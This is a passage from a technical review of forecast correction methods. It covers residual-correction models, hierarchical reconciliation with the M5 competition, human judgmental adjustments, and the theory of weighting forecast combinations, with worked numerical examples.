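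*Robust Residual Correction via Selective Deployment for Time Series Forecasting* (Xie, Hua and colleagues, 2026) presents CRC, a method that predicts a forecast's error from the recent history of the forecast variable and of the variables most correlated with it. A ridge regression predicts the part of the error that depends linearly on features of that history. A small neural network then estimates a further correction, which CRC caps in size and uses only where tests on held-out data support it.

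*RACE* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) predicts the error of each new forecast from the 60 past windows whose history and base forecast together most resemble the current ones. It rescales the errors from those windows, drops the ones that disagree most with the rest, and averages what remains. Matching on the base forecast helps because different models can make different errors on the same history. For blood glucose forecasts, the method reduced squared error by 21.3% when it matched on both, but by only 16.5% when it matched on history alone.

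*ECHO* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines two corrections. The first retrieves 20 similar histories and moves the base forecast at most halfway towards what followed them. The second works in the frequency domain, where a sequence is a sum of waves of different frequencies. A linear map predicts the waves in the error from those in the recent history and the base forecast. ECHO refits this map as outcomes arrive, and weights the two corrected forecasts by their past accuracy.

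MORA relies on the observation that much of the remaining error is slow-moving. On a weather dataset, Li and colleagues found that the slowest twelfth of the frequency components carried roughly 80% of the squared error of three forecasters. MORA therefore estimates the average level of the series over successive segments of the forecast period. It derives these "coarse future signals" entirely from past data, using the latest value, repeated recent patterns, seasonal templates and a ridge regression. If MORA's estimate for a segment is 212 and the base forecast averages 200, it adds part of the 12-unit difference to the forecast, depending on how reliable such differences were before.

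The table shows the gains that the developers of each method reported. The CRC average is calculated from its 28 published gains.

| Method and data | Base models | Average cut in squared error | Cases with higher squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC: 7 datasets on electricity, traffic and weather | 4 networks trained on each dataset | 4.4% | 2 of 28 dataset–model pairs |
| RACE: blood glucose | 4 foundation models | 21.3% | None of 4 models |
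| RACE: 10 web and cloud datasets | The same 4 | 1.4% | 14 of 40 dataset–model pairs |
| ECHO: 9 datasets on energy, traffic, weather and exchange rates | 5 foundation models | 9.3% | None of 45 dataset–model pairs |
| MORA: 8 datasets, long horizons | 6 networks trained on each dataset | 7.2% | 5 of 192 dataset–model–horizon settings |
| MORA: 4 traffic datasets, short horizons | The same 6 | 28.1% | 6 of 96 dataset–model–horizon settings |

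MORA thus lowered squared error in 277 of 288 settings, or 96.2%. The figures in the last column depend heavily on what counts as a case. The results for CRC's 28 pairs are averages over four horizons, from 96 to 720 steps ahead, which hide losses at the longest horizon. At 720 steps, on three of the four electricity-transformer datasets, CRC raised squared error in 8 of the 12 combinations of base model and dataset. RACE improved glucose forecasts on average for all four models, but 26% to 29% of individual forecasts received a correction that didn't help.

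The gains also depend on the error measure. ECHO lowered squared error in all 45 pairs but raised absolute error in seven. With Chronos-2, a foundation model from Amazon, it cut the squared error of solar power forecasts by about 1% but raised the absolute error by 6%. RACE lowered absolute error in only 17 of its 40 web and cloud pairs. This pattern is plausible for data with occasional large spikes, because a correction fitted to squared error predicts the mean error. A few spikes can dominate that mean, so the correction may shift many ordinary forecasts in the wrong direction.

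### Withholding the correction

Xie and colleagues compared applying CRC's correction everywhere with using the full method, which selects a forecast separately for each variable and each step ahead. The full method evaluates the base forecast, the ridge correction, and the ridge correction plus the neural network on held-out data. It uses the most accurate of the three if that improves on the base forecast by more than a small margin, and otherwise keeps the base forecast.

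| Dataset and steps ahead | Squared error, always corrected | Squared error, full method | Share no worse, always corrected | Share no worse, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer data, 96 | +18% | −5% | 8% | 80% |
| Transformer data, 336 | +30% | −5% | 11% | 80% |
| Weather, 96 | +7% | −16% | 34% | 79% |

The shares are percentages of the combinations of variable and step ahead. In the first setting, CRC's detailed results elsewhere in the paper show a gain of only 2%, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The harm from correcting everywhere is much clearer, since an average of only 7% of the combinations were no worse across three training runs in that setting.

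By construction, CRC's choice never raises the error on the held-out data used to make it, but it still raised the error on the later test data for about a fifth of the combinations. A correction with no real effect would look better than the base forecast on held-out data about half the time, and CRC makes this choice hundreds of times, so it selects some corrections by luck. The margin removes the smallest of these chance improvements.

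Counting how often a correction does harm can also mislead. For the 336-step transformer forecasts, a version with only the ridge correction and the held-out check left 97% of the combinations no worse, yet the average squared error rose by 1% because a few large losses outweighed the small gains elsewhere.

Shi and colleagues decide separately for each forecast whether to apply the proposed correction. They train a boosted-tree classifier to predict whether it will lower the squared error. The classifier's inputs include how closely the retrieved errors agree, how similar the past windows are and how large the correction would be. For web and cloud data, only 38% to 40% of the proposed corrections would have helped, compared with 53% to 57% of those the classifier accepted.

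That is a modest improvement in selection, but the classifier also rejected at least about half of the proposed corrections. It reduced the share of all web and cloud forecasts that received an unhelpful correction from about 60% to between 18% and 25%. The average cut in absolute error rose from 0.4% to 1.4%, while the average cut in squared error fell from 1.6% to 1.4%. For glucose, the classifier accepted more than 90% of the corrections and changed the averages very little.

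In the RACE experiments, Shi and colleagues also tested a plain mean correction, which adds the average past error at each step ahead to the forecast. Applying it to every web and cloud forecast raised squared error by 14% and absolute error by 22%. When they used the classifier to select which forecasts to correct, squared error barely changed and absolute error rose by about 1%.

A less drastic alternative is to shrink the correction. Li and colleagues scale each component of MORA's correction by its estimated reliability, then adjust the overall size using held-out data. ECHO can shift weight between its two corrections, though it never reverts fully to the base forecast. On exchange rates, its frequency-domain correction alone raised squared error by about 19%, whereas the weighted combination lowered it by about 5%.

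Cautious correction can also miss large gains. Xie and colleagues compared CRC with PIR, a method that retrieves similar past cases and revises the forecasts it flags as unreliable. CRC had the lower squared error in 18 of 28 pairs. But for a simple linear base model on one transformer dataset, PIR cut the error by about a third and CRC by only 5%.

### Errors from the wrong period

The second model needs to be trained on the base model's errors in forecasting data it was not fitted to. Residuals from the base model's training period are usually smaller than these errors and may follow a different pattern. For example, a flexible base model may fit the effect of promotions in its training months but fail to predict it in new ones. Its training residuals would then contain no promotion error for the second model to learn. Biswas and colleagues train their second transformer on training-period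 residuals, as Zhang did with the neural network.

Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem with out-of-fold predictions. They divide the training period into blocks and predict the segment averages in each block with a model fitted to the other blocks. MORA thus learns how much weight to give estimates made without that block's outcomes. Out-of-fold predictions don't help with the base model's errors if the base model was trained on the same blocks, so the final scaling on later, held-out data has to compensate.

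Foundation models avoid this problem only if the target series was absent from their pretraining data. Spoek and colleagues therefore checked the published list of Chronos-2's pretraining data before testing the model on heat demand. If the pretraining data included the outcomes, the model's past errors will be too small, and a correction learned from them may also be too small.

Using outcomes before they would be known makes the correction look better in a test than it could be in practice. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a forecast to ECHO's calibration sample only once all its outcomes are known. For forecasts 720 hours ahead, the newest usable forecast is 30 days old.

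RACE applies a similar date rule to past windows from the same series. For web and cloud data, it also retrieves windows from other series, but only from the first 70% of each. Because the series cover different years, some of these windows may date from after the forecast they correct. This probably matters little for unrelated computer systems, but it makes the test less strict than a rolling-origin test across all series.

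### When conditions change

A correction can also fail when the base model's errors change. CRC fixes its choices on one held-out period, so it depends on that period being representative. Xie and colleagues suggest refitting the correction on newer data after a large change, while leaving the base model unchanged.

ECHO refits its frequency-domain correction automatically. Under its standard settings, a refit requires 64 new completed forecasts issued 64 steps apart, which takes about 4,100 steps, or nearly six months of hourly data. Zhang and colleagues found small but consistent gains from these updates. The weights on the two corrections can change sooner because they also use the 32 most recent completed forecasts. These changing weights lowered the average squared error by about 0.8% compared with fixed weights chosen on held-out data, but fixed weights did better on some datasets.

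Even without a lasting change, similar histories can be followed by different outcomes. Shi and colleagues show a web example in which the retrieved histories had the same broad shape as the current one, but the outcome fluctuated rapidly. The smooth base forecast was already close to the average level, and the correction made it worse. Glucose varies more smoothly, and people share physiological patterns, which helps explain why RACE works much better on glucose data.

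### How far the gains carry over

The reported successes are not fully independent. CRC, ECHO and MORA share six test datasets, including one on weather and one on electricity use. The other four come from just two electricity transformers, each recorded at two time intervals. MORA's 288 settings combine 12 datasets, six base models and four horizons, so one favourable dataset can contribute 24 successes.

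Much of the gain also depends on the base model. MORA cut long-horizon squared error by 14.9% for DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, but by only 4.4% for TimeFilter, a stronger recent network. The gain likewise shrank when Li and colleagues gave three foundation models more history. MORA cut their squared error by an average of 24.0% with 96 past values as input, and by 6.9% with 512. Users could therefore get some of the 24.0% reduction by giving the model a longer history instead.

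RACE's gains were smaller on more varied data. Shi and colleagues ran it on 34 datasets from GIFT-Eval, a general forecasting benchmark, without requiring the series in each dataset to be closely related. Squared error fell by 4.7% and 3.5% for two foundation models, but by only 0.2% for Chronos-2 and 0.01% for Google's TimesFM 2.5.

Tests by other research groups are rare, but two of these papers compare their own methods with an earlier one, δ-Adapter. Li and colleagues found that its output-correcting version raised squared error by 18% on one transformer dataset and by 2% on weather data, and lowered it by about 4% on solar power. Zhang and colleagues, using a different base model and their own setup, found changes of less than 1% on transformer, exchange-rate and weather data. Both groups were testing a rival method and had little reason to tune it carefully, so these results may be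 too pessimistic. The results still suggest that gains from this kind of correction depend heavily on the setup.

On new data, a second model is more likely to cut a well-configured base model's squared error by a few per cent than by 20%, and it may not reduce absolute error at all. Larger gains are plausible when the base model is weak or when many closely related series share the same error patterns, as in glucose forecasting.

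Spoek and colleagues tested a two-stage design outside the usual benchmarks, on heat demand in two German district heating networks. They combined a foundation model's hourly forecast with short-term corrections at a finer time resolution. This generally gave a lower error in total heat demand over 12-hour periods than forecasting directly at the finer resolution. The result is some evidence for the two-stage design, but it doesn't show how much the corrections improved the hourly forecast.

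## Adjusting forecasts with aggregate totals and human judgement

Forecasters can also make corrections using information other than past errors. They can use a separate forecast of the total that the individual forecasts should add up to, or the judgement of someone who has information that isn't in the model.

### Rescaling products to match a total

Suppose the shop sells three products, and its model forecasts June sales of 100, 60 and 40 units, or 200 in all. A separate model of total sales forecasts 220. The manager can multiply every product forecast by 220/200 = 1.1. The table shows the result if June sales are 125, 58 and 39.

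| | Base forecast | Rescaled forecast | Sales | Base error | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 100 | 110 | 125 | +25 | +15 |
| Product B | 60 | 66 | 58 | −2 | −8 |
| Product C | 40 | 44 | 39 | −1 | −5 |
| Total | 200 | 220 | 222 | +22 | +2 |

The multiplier almost eliminates the error in the total, but it makes the forecasts for B and C worse because it raises all three forecasts when only product A's needed to go up. The absolute errors of the three products add up to 28 units both before and after the adjustment.

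Rescaling also treats the forecast of the total as exact, which helps only if that forecast is more accurate than the sum of the parts. Two pairs of benchmarks in the M5 competition show that this depends on the model. With ARIMA, forecasting total sales directly gave a scaled error of 0.615, against 0.829 for adding up the product forecasts. With exponential smoothing, the direct forecast was worse, at 0.470 against 0.426.

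### Minimum-trace reconciliation

Reconciliation generalises rescaling by revising the total as well as the parts. Its simplest version finds the forecasts closest to the base forecasts in squared distance whose parts sum to the total. In the example, this splits the gap of 20 units equally among the four forecasts, giving a total of 215 and products of 105, 65 and 45. Equal shares make little sense if some forecasts are much more reliable than others.

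The minimum-trace method, or MinT, which Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman published in 2019, takes reliability into account. It needs the base forecasts ŷ for every series at every level, a matrix *S* that records which series add up to which, and a matrix *W* with the variances and covariances of the base forecast errors. The reconciled forecasts are

ỹ = S(S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹ŷ.

Minimum trace reconciliation gives the smallest sum of error variances over all series among linear methods that keep unbiased forecasts unbiased. That sum is the trace of the covariance matrix of the reconciled forecasts' errors.

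Suppose the error variance is 100 for the total and 200, 60 and 40 for the three products, and the errors are uncorrelated. Each forecast then absorbs a share of the 20-unit gap in proportion to its error variance. The total falls by 5 to 215, and the products rise by 10, 3 and 2 to 110, 63 and 42. All four error variances fall, and their sum drops from 400 to 262. The new total is also a weighted average of the direct forecast and the sum of the product forecasts, ¾ × 220 + ¼ × 200, so part of the benefit comes from combining forecasts.

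These gains depend on MinT's assumptions. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) calls MinT the state of the art for reconciling point forecasts and cites a proof that MinT's forecasts are at least as accurate as the base forecasts. The proof requires unbiased base forecasts and the true *W*. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, point out that the first condition is strong because it means nothing in the history of any series can help predict the error of any base forecast. Most applications almost certainly violate this condition, because they forecast each series from its own past alone. If the forecast of the total in the example were 20 units too high, MinT would add 15 of those units to the product forecasts.

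The second condition is also hard to meet. Forecasters usually estimate the covariance matrix *W* from in-sample errors, according to *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026), and these errors tend to be too small. For the 42,840 series in M5, *W* has about 918 million distinct entries, but the data cover fewer than 2,000 days. *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* (2021) describes one remedy, which is to shrink the estimated covariances towards zero.

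The gains from reconciliation vary. In one set of tests in *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* (2024), MinT reconciliation lowered the top-level error by 3% on average but raised the error at some other levels. A simpler version that ignores the covariances lowered the top-level error by 6%. The gains can be larger with more data. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (2026) compares forecasts on M5 data with and without the reconciliation step. Reconciliation cut the average error score by 8% overall, by 20% for total sales, and by less than 1% for single products in single stores.

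Nguyen and colleagues argue that much of the usual gain may come from pooling information, because the forecast of one series often contains information about another. They therefore use ridge regression, which limits the noise, to predict each series from the base forecasts of all series. If every regression uses the same predictors and penalty, the resulting forecasts add up automatically. The method can improve even base forecasts that already add up, and it did better than the traditional approaches on datasets from earlier studies.

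### The second and fifth places in M5

M5 arranged its series in twelve levels, from total sales down to 30,490 product-store combinations. Teams submitted forecasts only for the lowest level, and the organisers summed them to get the rest. Each level counted equally in the final score. Many teams tried and failed to apply standard reconciliation methods, which Makridakis and colleagues attributed partly to the size and complexity of the hierarchy. Two of the five prize-winning teams used simpler adjustments.

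Matthias Anderer, who came second, trained boosted-tree models for each of the ten stores. The organisers describe multipliers applied to these models' forecasts, but according to *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts* (Anderer and Li, 2021), the multiplier λ was part of the training. Whenever a forecast was too low, the training procedure multiplied the gradient of the squared error by λ, so a value above 1 pushes forecasts up and a value below 1 pushes them down.

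Anderer then forecast the upper levels with N-BEATS, a neural network, and chose the λ at which the summed product forecasts came closest to the network's forecast of total sales. Anderer used the network's forecasts for the next four levels only as a check. The chosen λ was 0.95, and the final submission averaged five models with λ from 0.90 to 0.99. Adjusting λ changes the model rather than a finished forecast, but it serves the same purpose as the shop's factor of 1.1.

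Alan Lahoud, who came fifth, did rescale finished forecasts. He multiplied them so that the mean forecast for each department in each store equalled its mean sales over the previous 28 days. If a department had sold 1,000 units a day and the model forecast 950, he raised the forecast for every product in it by about 5%. This method assumes that a department's sales stay level from one four-week period to the next.

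The table compares the two with the winner, who averaged several tree models without such an adjustment, and with the best benchmark, which applied exponential smoothing to each product-store series. The figures are scaled errors.

| Level (number of series) | Winner | Second | Fifth | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (1) | 0.199 | 0.186 | 0.213 | 0.426 |
| State (3) | 0.310 | 0.294 | 0.324 | 0.514 |
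| Category (3) | 0.277 | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.478 |
| Department (7) | 0.365 | 0.349 | 0.361 | 0.557 |
| Store and department (70) | 0.573 | 0.594 | 0.595 | 0.728 |
| Product (3,049) | 0.966 | 1.023 | 0.995 | 1.012 |
| Product and state (9,147) | 0.929 | 0.964 | 0.950 | 0.969 |
| Product and store (30,490) | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.897 | 0.915 |
| Average of all 12 levels | 0.520 | 0.528 | 0.536 | 0.671 |

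### Who benefits from a correction to the total

Among the top 50 teams, Anderer's forecasts ranked first at four of the upper levels (state, category, department, and state by category). They ranked 48th, 49th and 48th at the three lowest levels. For products summed over all stores, they were slightly worse than exponential smoothing.

A small shared bias can explain such a pattern. Suppose the forecast for each of the 30,490 product-store series is on average 0.05 units a day too low, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 2 units. For a single series, removing the bias lowers the mean squared error by 0.06%. In the total, the biases add up to about 1,525 units a day, while the noise largely cancels and has a standard deviation of only 349. Removing the bias from the total lowers its mean squared error by 95%.

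A correction to the total therefore mainly helps people who plan with totals, such as a head office estimating revenue or planning a state's warehouse capacity. A store manager ordering one product gains almost nothing and may lose a little. The M5 score mostly measured accuracy on higher-level totals, because the three lowest levels made up only a quarter of the score despite containing 99.6% of the series. Anderer and Li say that they accept worse forecasts at the bottom levels in exchange for better ones at the top.

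The adjustment may not explain all of the weakness at the bottom level. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, found that Anderer's forecasts beat the exponential smoothing benchmark on only 6.7% of series, compared with 58.5% for the winner's. Kolassa links this to Anderer's submitting only whole numbers. Many products sell less than one unit a day, so rounding alone can make forecasts considerably less accurate.

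### Why the multipliers can't take the credit

Makridakis and colleagues judged the two teams' adjustments beneficial and suggested that they may have reduced bias and captured long-term trends better, but said their value needs further investigation. Anderer's system also differed from its rivals in other ways, such as using no past sales as inputs to the tree models and averaging five versions, so the final ranking reflects these choices as well as the adjustment.

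An ablation would separate them by switching off only one component and measuring the difference. Bojer recommends ablations for complex methods of this kind. Here, it would mean rerunning Anderer's system on the test period with λ = 1, and Lahoud's without the rescaling. Neither the organisers nor Anderer and Li report such a run.

The closest available evidence gives little support to the multipliers. In *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, Ma and Fildes (2021) trained a single tree model on all stores, with the winner's input variables and no adjustment. It scored 0.510 on the M5 test period, better than every team in the competition. N-BEATS was less accurate than this model at all five upper levels. For total sales, its error was 0.344, compared with 0.188 for the tree model. Aligning the tree model with N-BEATS could easily have made it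 worse.

But N-BEATS was more accurate than a second tree model, which used its own forecasts as inputs and had an error of 0.537 for total sales. The value of alignment therefore depends on which model is being aligned. A single multiplier also depends only on the average level of the network's forecasts, not their day-to-day pattern, so a network with poor daily forecasts could still have supplied a useful level.

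Ma and Fildes also ran their models on four earlier 28-day periods, where the unadjusted model that scored 0.510 on the test period scored between 0.515 and 0.683. Because scores varied this much between periods, the gap of 0.008 between first and second place is little evidence about which method is better. Ma and Fildes also found no consistent evidence that Lahoud's adjustment helped.

The best multiplier was just as unstable. Anderer and Li found that the best λ for the 28 days before the test period was 1.16, whereas the alignment chose 0.95 for the test period itself. A team that had learned its multiplier from the earlier errors would have raised its forecasts, while the alignment lowered them. This supports using a fresh forecast of the total, provided that forecast is good.

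Ma and Fildes had more success with formal reconciliation, but only when the input forecasts were good. They used an older least-squares version. It gave higher errors in all five periods than summing the product forecasts when they applied it to separate regressions for all 42,840 series. They then used one tree model for the nine upper levels and another for the three lowest. Reconciling the two models' forecasts lowered the average error in every period, by 0.4% to 1.8%, compared with using the upper-level model throughout and splitting its forecasts among products.

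### Adjustments by people

Human judgement can add information that sales records lack, such as a promotion planned for next month. The M2 competition tested this in real time between 1987 and 1989. Five participants forecast 29 series and could use inside information from the companies and their own knowledge of the economy. According to Makridakis and colleagues, their judgement did not improve on the statistical forecasts. With so few people and series, the competition could easily have missed a modest benefit.

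Field data from companies are far more plentiful. For *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected 66,068 one-period-ahead forecasts for 1,536 products at three manufacturers and a retailer. For each they had the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales. In most cases a committee from marketing, sales, production and logistics had reviewed the software's forecast and agreed any change. The manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer 8% to 14%, depending on the product group. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* reports that the pharmaceutical company in the study held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

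| | Forecasts | Upward adjustments, mean (median) | Downward adjustments, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers, monthly | 10,328 | 58% (20%) | 22% (14%) |
| Retailer, weekly | 55,740 | 61% (33%) | 40% (27%) |

The percentages give the size of the change relative to the software's forecast. The published version of the study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), reports that adjustments increased accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, and small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones.

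The effect of adjustment size is plausible, because a planner usually needs a definite reason, such as a promotion, to change a forecast by 50%. Small changes may be reactions to noise. Fildes and colleagues cite experiments in which people saw false patterns in random variation, and one in which people kept adjusting even though the screen showed that this was losing them money. Fildes and Goodwin list a large error in the previous forecast among the reasons planners intervene. A planner who adds that whole error to the next forecast is making an intercept correction by hand, which doubles the mean squared error if nothing has changed.

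Planners are optimistic and make larger changes upwards than downwards, so they are more likely to overshoot when they raise a forecast. Suppose the software forecasts 200 units, the manager raises this to 300 for a promotion, and sales reach 240. The manager was right to expect more, but the error grew from 40 to 60. An adjustment in the right direction reduces the error only if it is less than twice the change that was needed, which here means less than 80 units.

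Later evidence is less favourable than the original averages. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products, with some variation between datasets. A company can therefore gain on average from a few well-informed adjustments even when many of the others achieve nothing.

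### Correcting the planners' own bias

Fildes and colleagues found the adjusted forecasts in their four companies to be both biased and inefficient, meaning that the planners had not made the best use of the information they had. Such errors are partly predictable, so a statistical correction can follow the human one. A simple version regresses the change that was needed on the change that the planner made:

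sales − software forecast = a + c × adjustment + noise.

If *c* is 1 and *a* is 0, the planners' adjustments are right on average. If *c* is 0.5, they are twice as large as they should be, and the company should apply only half of each. In the promotion example, that would give a forecast of 250 and an error of 10. Upward and downward adjustments need separate coefficients because planners handle good and bad news differently. Most products have too few adjustments for a reliable estimate, so it makes sense to pool products with similar histories.

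This correction works only while the planners' habits persist. Bias can come from incentives that change with a new sales target or manager, and in one multinational 92% of the forecasters surveyed thought office politics influenced their forecasts. Planners who discover that the software halves their adjustments may also start to double them. The company would then have to re-estimate *c* regularly, using separate records of the software's forecast, the planner's change and the corrected forecast.

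## Averaging point forecasts and estimating their weights

A planner needs a reason to adjust a forecast, such as a promotion. Averaging several forecasts of the same quantity requires no such reason, and the forecaster doesn't have to know which of them is wrong. Suppose the shop's first model forecasts 200 units, a second model forecasts 224, and sales are 222. The squared errors are 484 and 4, or 244 on average. The average forecast, 212, misses by 10 units, so its squared error is 100. The difference of 144 is the squared distance of each forecast from 212. The same identity holds for any set of forecasts and any outcome:

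squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasts − their average squared distance from the average.

The squared error of an average forecast is therefore never larger than the average of its members' squared errors, and the gain is largest when the members disagree most. The average can still be worse than the best member, as in this example, where the second model missed by only 2 units.

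### How much averaging can gain

Suppose *N* unbiased forecasts have the same error variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors is the sum of all their variances and covariances, *N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*σ². Dividing by *N*² gives

error variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r)/N.

With five forecasts and an error correlation of 0.6, the average has a mean squared error of 0.68σ², 32% lower than that of a single forecast. Adding more forecasts of the same kind can't reduce it below 0.6σ², because averaging doesn't cancel the errors they share. Whatever the correlation, *N* forecasts achieve a fraction (*N* − 1)/*N* of the largest possible reduction, so two achieve half of it and five achieve 80%. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) describes a similar pattern in an early experiment with human judges, where most of the improvement came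 from the first two or three forecasts.

Forecasters' errors are usually highly correlated, since forecasters use much the same data and face the same surprises. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, found that errors in American GDP forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters were positively correlated for every pair of forecasters, and strongly for most, even after removing an estimate of the surprises common to everyone. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, recommend mixing different types of model or sources of information to lower the correlation.

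Averaging does not remove a bias that all the forecasts share, so that bias makes up a larger part of the remaining error. If each of the five forecasts is also too low by σ/2 on average, each has a mean squared error of 1.25σ², and the bias accounts for 20% of it. Their average has a mean squared error of 0.68σ² + 0.25σ² = 0.93σ², and the bias accounts for 27%.

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes adding about half of an average forecast's latest error to the next average forecast, a partial intercept correction. If the errors average zero and successive errors have correlation φ, this multiplies the mean squared error by 1.25 − φ. The correction helps only when φ exceeds 0.25, and it raises the mean squared error by 25% when the errors are independent. The paper reports that a coefficient near 0.5 often improves accuracy substantially, which suggests that the errors of average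 forecasts are often persistent.

### Weights that minimise the error

Equal weights ignore differences in accuracy. Bates and Granger (1969) worked out the weights that minimise the error variance of a combination of two unbiased forecasts. If the errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance *c*, the best weight on the first forecast is

w = (σ₂² − c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c),

and the second forecast gets 1 − *w*. Take a pair with error standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.7, so that *c* is 0.84. The best weight on the first forecast is 0.60/0.76, or 0.79, which gives an error variance of 0.966. The first forecast alone has an error variance of 1, and the equal average has 1.03. Even perfect weights gain little here, only 3% over the better forecast and 6% over the average.

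With more forecasts, the weights come from the whole covariance matrix of the errors, Σ. In vector form, with **1** a column of ones, they are

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1).

Some weights can be negative. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that two forecasts both get positive weights only if the correlation between their errors is below the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger one. That limit is 0.83 in the example. If the correlation were 0.9, the best weights would be 1.29 and −0.29. The second forecast's errors would then be mainly a larger version of the first's, so subtracting part of the second forecast would cancel some of the first's error. A small mistake in the estimated correlation can therefore turn a positive weight into a negative one.

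Granger and Ramanathan (1984) pointed out that an ordinary regression of past outcomes on past forecasts produces these weights:

y = a + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + v.

Leaving out the constant *a* and forcing the weights to sum to one gives the optimal weights of Bates and Granger. Granger and Ramanathan preferred to drop both restrictions. The constant then removes any average bias, and the weights can also shrink forecasts that vary too much. With a single forecast, the unrestricted regression is the line that Mincer and Zarnowitz fitted. Dropping the restrictions adds coefficients to estimate, and Clemen lists several papers that disputed the recommendation.

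Bates and Granger also suggested a simpler rule, which is to ignore the covariances and weight each forecast by the inverse of its past mean squared error:

wᵢ = (1/MSEᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/MSEⱼ).

For the pair, this gives the better forecast a weight of 0.59 and the combined forecast an error variance of 0.997. These weights are always positive, and they are close to equal unless the forecasts differ greatly in accuracy. Versions for unstable series use only recent errors or give old errors less weight.

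Shrinkage is another compromise, in which the forecaster estimates the optimal weights and then moves them part of the way towards equality, just as one can apply only part of an estimated bias correction. Wang and colleagues describe a method from Diebold and Shin (2019) that first sets some weights to zero and then shrinks the rest towards equality.

### The cost of estimating a weight

All these calculations assumed that the variances and the covariance were known. A forecaster has to estimate them from *n* past errors. The error of the combined forecast is *e*₂ − *w*(*e*₂ − *e*₁), so choosing *w* amounts to regressing the second forecast's errors on the difference between the two. The residual variance of that regression is 0.966 and the variance of the difference is 0.76, which makes the variance of the estimated weight about 0.966/(0.76*n*). A wrong weight does harm in proportion to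 how far apart the forecasts are, so

added error = variance of the weight × variance of the difference = 0.966/n.

Perfect weights improve on equal weights by 1.03 − 0.966 = 0.064. Estimating the weights loses more than that until the number of past errors, *n*, reaches about 15. The estimated weights don't beat the better forecast alone until *n* reaches about 29.

The table compares four ways of weighting the pair. Its figures are expected squared errors from the same approximation, with normally distributed errors.

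| Past errors | Equal weights | Inverse-error weights | Estimated optimal weights | Halfway between optimal and equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.030 | 1.007 | 1.063 | 1.006 |
| 15 | 1.030 | 1.003 | 1.031 | 0.998 |
| 30 | 1.030 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 1.030 | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.985 |

Inverse-error weights do well on short records because estimating them adds only about a tenth as much error as estimating the optimal weights. They stop improving early because they converge to a weight of 0.59 instead of the optimal 0.79. Moving the estimated optimal weights halfway toward equal weights gives the lowest error in the first three rows.

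Estimating the weights adds more error as the number of forecasts grows. For *m* forecasts and *n* past errors, Elliott and Liao put the added error variance at (*m* − 1)/*n* of the optimal error variance, under conditions that favour the regression. With ten forecasts and 40 past errors, the combination's error variance would be about 22% higher than with the true weights. Wang and colleagues cite tests in which unrestricted regression did very badly with many forecasts, and others in which regression weights restricted to be positive did at least as well as the simple average.

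### The forecast combination puzzle

Estimated weights often do worse than equal weights in practice, although truly optimal weights can't in theory. Stock and Watson (2004) named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and, on average, worse than those from a simple autoregression, which uses only past growth. Combinations often beat the autoregression. The most successful ones, such as the mean, reacted least to how well each forecast had recently done.

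Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. This estimation error also made equal weights more accurate when fewer than 15 past forecast errors were available. Their simulations support the old advice to ignore the covariances. According to Clemen, Newbold and Granger had reached the same conclusion from real series in 1974. Smith and Wallis also re-examined a study by Stock and Watson and concluded that the simple average's advantage there had "no practical significance". In that study, the puzzle is mostly why the sophisticated weights did not beat the simple average, since they were only slightly less accurate.

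Claeskens and colleagues include the estimation error in the theory, whereas the usual derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers that are estimated only afterwards. When the weights are random, the variance of the combined forecast gains the term already calculated for the pair. The combination can also be biased even though each forecast is unbiased, because the forecaster usually estimates the weights from the same data as the forecasts. The bias equals the covariance between the estimated weight and the difference between the two forecasts. Estimated optimal weights are therefore not guaranteed to beat equal weights, or even a single forecast.

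Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain from better weights is small, so Elliott and Liao measured that gain. They formed 6,648 groups of three from the survey of GDP forecasters, each made up of people who had forecast more than 40 of the same quarters. Estimated weights beat equal weights for every group on the data used to fit them, as they must. On new data, equal weights did better for about half of the groups.

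Elliott and Liao also drew error correlations at random for groups of equally accurate forecasters, allowing no negative correlations or optimal weights. In the vast majority of draws, equal weights did less than 5% worse than the true optimal weights. With seven forecasts and 100 past errors, estimated weights do about 6% worse than the true optimal weights, a loss larger than the possible gain over equal weights in nearly all draws. With 200 past errors, the loss from estimation is still larger than the possible gain in about 90% of draws. These figures depend on the assumption of equal accuracy, which fits professional forecasters better than it fits an arbitrary collection of models.

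### Unstable relations and weak tests

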